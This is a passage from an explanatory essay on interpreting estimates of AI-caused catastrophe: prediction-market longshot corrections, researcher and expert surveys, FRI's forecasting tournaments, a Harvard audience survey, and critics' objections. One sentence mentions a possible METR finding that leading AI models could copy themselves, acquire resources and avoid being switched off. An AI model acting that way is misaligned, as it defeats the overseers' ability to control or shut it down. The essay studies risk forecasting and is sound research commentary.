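Someone who buys NO at 92 cents and wins earns about 2.1% a year. If traders need 4% a year and the exchange pays no interest, even those who think the disaster is impossible won't buy NO when YES trades below about 15 cents. The delay before payout could therefore explain the entire 8-cent price of YES. At that price, traders who put the chance anywhere between zero and 9.4% would stay out of the market.

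If the exchange pays 3.5% interest on open positions, only traders who put the chance between about 6% and 8% would stay out of a contract priced at 8 cents. People who think the disaster is nearly impossible would have a reason to sell, so the price is much better evidence that traders take the risk seriously. But for traders who could earn 10% a year in the stock market, the return they give up while waiting for the contract to settle could still explain the whole 8 cents, even with the interest.

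Past losses on longshots suggest different corrections.

| Past pattern applied to an 8-cent price | Implied probability |
|---|---|
| Polymarket Tech longshots, equal weight per market (20.7% loss) | 6.3% |
| Polymarket Tech longshots, equal weight per dollar (18.9% loss) | 6.5% |
| Kalshi, line fitted to YES contracts | 6.5% |
| Kalshi, average for contracts up to 10 cents (60% loss) | 3.2% |
| Kalshi politics, more than a month before closing | 1.4% |

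The 3.2% is probably too low, because the Kalshi average includes fees and much cheaper contracts. The line fitted to Kalshi's prices gives almost the same result as Polymarket's Tech category. The 1.4% comes from a slope for political questions only, which may be noisy.

None of these patterns carries over safely to a four-year contract. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's Polymarket data cover less than three and a half years, from November 2022 to March 2026, so a four-year market opened in that period would enter their averages only if it settled early. When a market on whether a disaster will happen by a deadline settles early, the disaster has usually happened, so the sample would include the winning longshots and omit the losing ones.

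They also don't adjust returns for the time between a purchase and the outcome, so a 20% loss over one day counts the same as a 20% loss over a year. The evidence for Tech is limited, covering 1,016 events and 1.1% of the money spent, and nearly a tenth of that money was in markets that had not yet settled.

Applying both the longshot correction and the correction for waiting would count some of the error twice. Traders in the Polymarket and Kalshi samples also had to wait for their money, though not for long, so their losses already include the effect of waiting.

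Doubt about the payout has the opposite effect, lowering the price a buyer will pay for a given probability of catastrophe. If a buyer wants a 4% annual return on money that earns no interest, expects the exchange to fail in half of all such disasters, and values a dollar afterwards as much as a dollar now, paying 8 cents makes sense only if they put the chance of catastrophe at about 19% or more. Depending on who is trading and what they expect, the same price could reflect a probability estimate of almost zero or nearly one in five.

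### Correcting a median of 5%

The AI researchers' median estimate of 5% needs no adjustment for interest or lost payouts. The largest known change comes from using the mean instead, which is 16.2%. Sampling error is much smaller, at about 1.2 percentage points either way for the mean.

Calculating a geometric mean would require replacing the zeros with a small positive number. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, so roughly one in 20 must have answered zero or very close to it. If 5% of the answers are zeros, replacing them with 0.0001% instead of 0.1% lowers the geometric mean by nearly 30% but doesn't change the median.

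Rounding matters less. A researcher who answers only in multiples of five and writes 5% could mean anything from 2.5% to 7.5%.

The effect of the answer scale is much harder to estimate. If asking for odds lowered the researchers' answers tenfold, their median would fall from 5% to 0.5%. If they reacted as strongly as the public did, it would fall to about 1 in 12 million. A reaction that strong seems very unlikely from people who work with numbers every day, but a tenfold effect is plausible enough that the 5% could be wrong by more than any of the averaging rules would suggest.

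### Can forecasters tell large risks from small ones?

The LEAP experts do better on the tenfold test. They put the probability of the same catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 under slow progress, 1% by 2030 under rapid progress, and 10% by 2100 under rapid progress. Someone who used "1%" to mean "unlikely" would not have made these distinctions. The experts may still have exaggerated or understated the differences.

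FRI also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave it 35%. Superforecasters gave much lower estimates than AI experts for extinction in the XPT but slightly higher ones for this smaller disaster, so they can't simply be reluctant to give high numbers on questions about AI.

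The two groups seem to disagree more about whether a disaster would keep growing than about whether one will happen. Some LEAP forecasters wrote that they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

The Harvard survey can't be tested this way, because its lowest option was "under 5%". An audience member who put the probability at 0.001% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 4%.

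The third test, comparison with outcomes, can also be applied to forecasts of the smaller disaster. Both groups gave even odds that, if it happened by 2050, it would happen by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a chance of about 31% by 2035 for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters. These two forecasts are too close together for a single outcome to favor either group, and being right about 50 deaths would not show much skill at forecasting 800 million.

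### Asking the same people again

A considered belief about AI risk should change when people learn something important and otherwise stay about the same. In the XPT, four months of argument halved the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 and lowered the superforecasters' by about a quarter. The experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller, more intensive version in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes two groups of 11 people, chosen because they strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the concerned group put the probability at 25% and the skeptics at 0.1%. After perhaps 50 to 100 hours of work per person, the participants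 understood one another's arguments well, but their estimates had hardly converged.

FRI also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups' estimates closer. The best one it found would narrow the 25-point gap by only about one point on average. One candidate was whether METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, would conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The skeptics said this would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance. To be consistent, they should lower their estimate to about 0.09% if it doesn't happen, so by their own forecast there is a 99% chance that the result would barely change their estimate.

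Karger reports a more hopeful result from the same project. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in nearly all economically important areas by 2100, with the skeptics giving a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. When FRI extended the deadline for catastrophe to 1,000 years and included other very bad outcomes, such as AI halving the population and leaving the survivors miserable, the skeptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. The groups' estimates, which had differed 250-fold, now differed by a third. Because FRI changed both the deadline and the event, we can't tell how much each change narrowed the gap, but many of the skeptics evidently don't think AI is safe in the long run.

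An audience at Harvard University shifted its views on AI risk within about an hour. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke there for 13 minutes, discussed the arguments with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and took audience questions for 13. About 180 people attended, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* matched the answers of 89 who completed a survey both before and after.

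The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range, six chose a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their answers more.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
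| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, familiarity with the topic had no significant relationship with people's estimates, but newcomers changed theirs more readily afterwards. A newcomer's estimate is therefore weaker evidence than the same estimate from someone who has thought about the topic for years, although the expert row covers only ten people, two of whom changed their estimates.

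Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves, and it had no comparison group that attended a different talk. Some people may have raised their answers because they had just heard a speaker argue for a high one. But three in five didn't change their answer, and the mean rose proportionally much less than the XPT experts' median fell. These results weaken the apparent contrast between stubborn forecasters and a suggestible audience.

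Staying put is no proof of accuracy either. The skeptics and the concerned group both held firm, and they can't both be right.

### The case for publishing numbers

Karger mainly argues that governments already rely on unstated forecasts of these risks. Participants in a congressional hearing on AI and extinction assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but they rarely say how large they think it is. Once FRI publishes estimates from experts and accurate forecasters, critics can say that an estimate is too high or too low and explain what those people missed. Karger accepts that both groups might be wrong, and that nobody yet knows how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events.

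He compares the project to surveys of inflation forecasts, which economists have run since the 1960s. When a survey repeats the same question, a constant bias affects every round, so the direction of change can be informative even if the level is wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to do this for AI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first time LEAP repeated a question, a forecast of AI's effect on society by 2040 that panelists had first answered in the summer of 2025. The comparison is limited because economists soon learn the actual inflation rate and can correct the forecasters who keep getting it wrong.

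Estimates can also rank risks correctly even if their overall level is biased. FRI calculated how much of the total risk of catastrophe each LEAP expert attributed to AI. The median was about 67% if AI progress is rapid and 30% if it is slow. These shares stay the same if a survey format makes all answers ten times too high, but they change if it pulls all answers toward the middle of the scale. With the 9% pull toward 50% that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to Kalshi, true risks of 10% and 2% would appear as 13.6% and 6.3%, reducing a fivefold difference to about twofold.

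Forecasts under different assumptions are the most useful for decisions. The LEAP experts' median risk of catastrophe by 2100 is 10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress. If these were the only two possibilities, a policy that reduced the chance of rapid progress from 50% to 40% would lower the risk from 6% to 5.2%. If all the experts' estimates are ten times too high, the policy would still reduce the risk, but by 0.08 percentage points instead of 0.8.

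The difference between the two scenarios may not be due to speed alone. The concerned group in FRI's 2023 project said a war between major powers would greatly change their estimates, perhaps because it would push governments to invest heavily in AI. War may therefore be more likely in a world with rapid AI progress, and slowing AI down would not remove the danger from the war.

### What the critics answer

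Shendruk objects that a figure such as 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim that no data support. She also thinks it distracts from what the AI industry is doing now. Karger's argument doesn't fully answer her objection, because the public rarely sees the carefully labelled numbers. Hubinger's post gave no method, and even a critic who quoted it gave a shorter deadline than the post did. But "AI could kill us all" is harder to dispute without a number, because it is true whether the probability is 0.001% or 50%.

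Karger grants that policymakers have good reason to distrust a number from a group of strangers recruited online. They find it easier to use an analyst's account of how something might happen. LEAP partly addresses this by collecting written reasons along with its forecasts.

Other critics reject the question. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey after reading it. He felt many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many other skeptics also declined, their absence raised the survey's estimates.

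Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers open-ended questions. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the answers suggest they are not. This is good evidence of what researchers worry about unprompted, but it doesn't contradict a median estimate of 5%. Someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still mention job losses or misinformation first.

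Organisations can also misreport their own questions. According to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute openly corrected its first LEAP report after readers noticed an error in how it had presented a question about other people's predictions. A news story based on the first version could still repeat the error.

Published estimates may also influence later ones. In Kauk's study, 18% of the language models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk concludes that the models are probably not giving independent judgments. The models' answers varied only a fifth as much as the researchers' did. Someone who asks several chatbots about extinction may get roughly 10% each time and think that separate sources agree, when much of the agreement could come from the same few polls. Estimates rose from about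 7% for the cheapest models to 13% for the most expensive, which repetition of published figures alone doesn't explain. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether they still give similar answers.
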